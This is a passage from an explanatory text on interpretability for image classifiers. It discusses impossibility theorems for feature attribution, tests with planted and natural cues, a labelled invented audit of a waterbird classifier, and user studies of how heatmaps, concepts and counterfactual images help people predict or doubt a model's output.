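Experiments with planted cues can only test particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a theorem that applies to every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the total change in output from the baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

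The theorem also assumes a sufficiently varied class of models, such as neural networks. For any number and any way the output might respond to small changes in one feature, such a class contains a model that responds that way near the image. Every complete and linear method gives that number as the feature's attribution in this model.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the class score depends only on the amount of water, which is 2 in the image and 0 in the baseline:

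| Amount of water | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Score of model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |

Water is the only feature, so completeness forces its attribution to be 2 − 0 = 2 in both models. But a little more water raises A's score and lowers B's. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the models apart, so they can only guess whether adding water would raise the score.

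Running the model on an image with slightly more water directly measures how the added water affects the model's output. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only what can be inferred from the attribution alone. But each query tests only one change, and on a real photograph the result depends on the quality of the edit.

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, not that training usually produces them. In this example, the attribution correctly gives the effect of removing all the water, but this isn't guaranteed when several features interact. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM because they are not complete. The gradient would distinguish A from B here, though only for small changes in the water.

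*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of features that vary together can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. If reeds and water nearly always appear together, one network may rely on the reeds and an equally accurate one on the water, so a ranking that is right for one network will be wrong for the other.

### From planted cues to natural ones

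People can reasonably disagree about how much a success with planted cues proves. Planted cues are often easier to find than natural ones because they are conspicuous, sit in one place and have a strong effect. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans particularly strongly. Of their triggers, the ordinary objects most resemble a natural shortcut, and these worked less than half as often as the stickers. Sex may be a natural cue spread over much of a chest X-ray, and OSCAR's reweighting did little there. The best settings can also change with the type of image. Integrated gradients did better with a black baseline on the cartoon birds, but with a different baseline on photographs.

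However, Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts for their birds and found that the results hardly changed. The ResNet-50 results for cartoon birds and photographs also differ by at most 0.02 for three of the four general-purpose methods in the table above, with Grad-CAM the exception (leaving aside the version with absolute values). This is encouraging, though it covers only one type of network. Failing such a test is also more informative than passing it, because if a method can't find a bright square that decides the prediction, there is little reason to expect it to find something subtler.

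The best compromise is to plant a cue resembling the suspected one in the same kind of images, then train the same type of network on them. Penzel and Denzler did this by blending real coloured patches into photographs of melanomas. The cue should also be tested at several strengths, down to the weakest that would matter in use, because a method that finds a cue with a 95% correlation may miss one with 60%. Networks trained without the cue are also needed to measure false alarms.

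## Reporting the result and what viewers take from it

An analyst who has measured an effect, drawn a map and tested both can still easily claim too much when reporting the result. Averages hide differences between images, and percentages look like shares of credit that nobody measured.

### A constructed audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier correctly labels 200 photographs of waterbirds on water. The score is the margin, "waterbird" minus "landbird". An analyst replaces the water with land and, in a separate sham edit, swaps one water texture for another. They also ablate the water direction in one layer, and delete pixels in the order given by a concept map for water.

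| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average margin on the original images | 4.0 |
| Average fall when land replaces the water | 2.6 |
| Average fall after the sham edit | 0.2 |
| Average fall after ablating the water direction | 2.0 |
| Average fall after ablating a random direction | 0.1 |
| Deletion area for the water map | 0.31 |
| Deletion area for a random order | 0.52 |
| Images whose label changes when land replaces the water | 22% |

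The land edit lowers the margin by 2.4 more than the sham edit does, and 2.4 is 60% of 4.0. These results justify the following conclusion:

> In 200 correctly classified photographs of waterbirds on water, replacing the water with land lowered the margin for "waterbird" from 4.0 to 1.4 on average. Subtracting the effect of a sham edit leaves a drop of 2.4 specific to the water, or 60% of the average margin. Replacing the water changed the label in 22% of the images. Ablating the water direction lowered the margin by 2.0, compared with 0.1 for a random direction, so the classifier's output also depends on this direction. Deleting pixels in the order of the water map lowered the output faster than deleting them in random order.

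"Specific to the water" here means water as opposed to land. The new background may have added evidence for "landbird" as well as removing evidence for "waterbird". Reporting the two class scores separately would show the size of each effect.

The edit and the ablation may affect different things, so we also can't conclude that the water direction accounts for 2.0 of the 2.4 points. Applying both to the same images would help settle this. A combined fall of about 2.7 points would suggest they remove mostly the same evidence, while a fall near 4.6 would suggest they remove different evidence.

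The model may still use the bird. The analyst never altered it, and 78% of the images kept the label "waterbird" without any water, so something else in them supports that label. The remaining 40% does not measure the bird's contribution, because the effects of removing two features separately need not add up to the whole score, as in the example of the classifier that needs both of a dog's eyes.

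*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a classifier that used a watermark to recognise photographs of safes. The researchers zeroed the 20 most relevant filters that responded to the watermark, one after another. The filters had helped but were not decisive, so the network must also have used other features.

It also does not follow that water matters equally in every image. If every image had a margin of 4.0 and lost 2.6, no label would change. Two very different situations could produce the reported results:

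- Every image loses 2.6, and 44 of the 200 had a margin below 2.6 to begin with.
- Every image starts at 4.0, but 44 lose 6.5 and the other 156 lose only 1.5.

The average fall is 2.6 and the label changes in 22% of images in both cases. Only the individual results can tell them apart.

### What a reader needs in order to check the claim

A reader can judge a conclusion like this one only if the analyst gives:

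- the score, and its average before any change
- the replacement value, which here is a land background for the pixels and zero for the water direction
- the layer in which the analyst fitted and ablated the direction
- the controls and their results, including how large a change each control made
- the spread across images, including any in which the margin rose
- the failed cases, meaning how many edits the analyst discarded and why.

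Discarding edits can change the result. If the analyst started with 250 photographs, dropped 50 because the edit looked wrong, and water had no effect in those 50, the average fall over all 250 would be 2.1, not 2.6. *RoentMod*, a tool that adds signs of disease to healthy chest X-rays, is a real example. After a study with human readers, the researchers removed every image that looked unrealistic or had gained an unintended disease. Because different models' probabilities are not directly comparable, they also converted each predicted probability to a percentile of the model's predictions for the whole set of patients, and reported the median change.

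The spread should include the direction of each effect. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, drew two kinds of cartoon animal from eight blocks. The position of the legs distinguished the classes, and the researchers also made body colour and block shape correlate with the class. They then changed one property at a time in the drawings and recorded the classifier's response. The last column of the table is the share of the variation in the score change that a straight line can predict from the change in the property:

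| Property changed | Label changes | Median size of score change | Predictable share (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Body colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The first two measures, label changes and absolute effects, make bending look about as important as block shape. They don't show that only block shape had a consistent direction of effect.

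### Predicting the classifier

Even an accurate report may not help its readers understand the classifier. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's output, in an experiment with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions, and most participants also saw heatmaps. They all then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps at this stage because a heatmap could give away the answer without teaching participants anything about the classifier. The CRAFT results described earlier come from the same test.

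Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants after screening. One used a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape, and the third used red foxes and kit foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps, combined over the three sessions. SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image.

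| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Pixel gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Conspicuous areas, found without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, and the pixel gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude from the last row that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small and the results for the leaves show the opposite.

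Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything were slightly less useful. The deletion area of 0.31 in the constructed audit is therefore evidence about how the map relates to the classifier, but not about whether anyone will understand the map.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the highlighted regions look alike in both classes, since a map doesn't show which property of a region matters. They found that the more similar the regions looked, the less the maps helped. This explanation is plausible, but they used only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, such as how often the classifier was wrong.

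### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge.

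The table gives results for photographs of birds. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are networks that compare parts of an image with patches from training images.

| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the correct class when the model was right | Chose the correct class when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
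| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the explanations may not have caused it, because the study had no group without explanations. They left that group out because, with the class names hidden, it would have had nothing to judge by. The difference between the first two columns is more informative, at only 5 points for Grad-CAM but about 20 for ProtoPNet, whose explanations did more to help participants tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

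The results for Grad-CAM also show why a faithful map may not expose an error. When the model was wrong, participants did about as well as chance at choosing the correct class, but when asked which class the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. A faithful map of a wrong prediction shows the evidence for that prediction, and it may look as convincing as any other map to someone who isn't a bird expert.

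*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of *HIVE*, arguing that people differ too much in how they use fine-grained ratings and that *HIVE* hid the activation values that prototype networks rely on. These criticisms are a reason for caution about the last two rows, but they don't affect the Grad-CAM results in the distinction task.

Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk use.

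### Concept displays and counterfactual images

Sixt and colleagues used their cartoon animals to compare two alternatives to heatmaps. They showed 240 people one of three displays and asked which of five properties were relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the classifier's output changed. Another saw concepts, each illustrated by five images with highlighted regions. A third group saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score. After exclusions, 192 participants remained, and guessing would give 50%:

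| Display | All five properties | Leg position | Body colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people notice the colour bias, but they also misled some about the background, which the classifier hardly used. The background had changed very slightly along with the animal, and of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that it was relevant. So a small unintended change in an edit can mislead viewers even when it has little effect on the classifier.

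Participants did worse than guessing with the concept display. Highlighted regions can't separate colour from shape when both belong to the same animal, and some participants expected a relevant feature to have its own highlight. The concepts were also a poor choice, since their correlations with the class score were only 0.21 to 0.34. The result is good evidence against displaying concepts that merely occur in the network, but weaker evidence against displaying concepts that strongly affect its output.

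CRAFT, which ranks concepts by their effect on the output, did much better in the husky-or-wolf test. Fel and colleagues also tested a version that showed only example images for each concept, without locating the concepts on the image being explained, and it was among the best methods for huskies and leaves. Participants in those tests had to predict outputs, not name the relevant properties, which may partly explain the disagreement with Sixt and colleagues. Both tasks are harder than the matching task that Elisha and colleagues used for ConEx, in which participants could select up to three of five candidates. If a response counted as correct whenever it included the right candidate, choosing three at random would succeed 60% of the time.

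*GANterfactual* reports a clearer advantage for counterfactual images. 118 people, few with experience in health care, predicted whether a classifier would diagnose pneumonia in each of 12 chest X-rays. They could use a slider to blend each X-ray into a counterfactual image, a LIME map or a map from layer-wise relevance propagation. Those with counterfactual images predicted the classifier's diagnoses much better than those with either kind of map, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

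However, participants could see the explanation while they made their predictions. If the slider makes cloudy lungs clear, a participant can infer that the classifier labeled the original as pneumonia, because the counterfactual image is supposed to reverse the decision. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the maps. Participants in the counterfactual group also wrote better descriptions of what the classifier relied on, which is harder to attribute to such hints. But the researchers scored these descriptions by whether they mentioned opacity, the sign that defined the disease in the training data, not against an independent measurement of what the classifier used.

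The group that saw counterfactual images understood the classifier better than the group that saw LIME maps, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted it. Measuring viewers' trust is therefore a poor way to find out how well they understand a classifier.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* studied clinical users who diagnosed genetic syndromes from faces. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance over showing the AI's predictions alone, and they rated the heatmaps as not very useful. The researchers think counterfactual images might be more intuitive, but caution that the pneumonia task was considerably simpler than theirs.

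*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces heatmaps with line drawings that emphasise the concepts behind a prediction. The researchers showed 176 participants displays of facial expressions for 33 to 167 milliseconds, then asked which expression and facial movements each display conveyed. The drawings did much better than heatmaps, which participants saw without the photograph underneath. This comparison measures how quickly a display communicates, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from whether viewers can predict what a model would do. The method also adjusts each drawing to match the predicted label, so viewers may recognise "happy" in a drawing even if the classifier used other features.

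Another approach lets users change the concepts and see the new prediction. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts made fewer such changes over time, and fewer when they also had heatmaps. The researchers suggest that the heatmaps gave enough insight into the model. But the participants said they gave little weight to the model's predictions, so they may have had less reason to investigate it.

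An analyst can test a display on its intended viewers at modest cost. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study with 50 participants, and Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one display with their sorted grid costs about £1,400. For the waterbird audit, one group could see the original and edited photographs with their margins, and another group could see only the originals and their margins. Both groups would then predict the classifier's output for new photographs, including some it gets wrong, with no explanation shown. The photographs shown to the first group should include some in which water had little effect. Many participants in the cartoon-animal study expected every image to fit the rule, and the exceptions led most of them to miss the colour bias.
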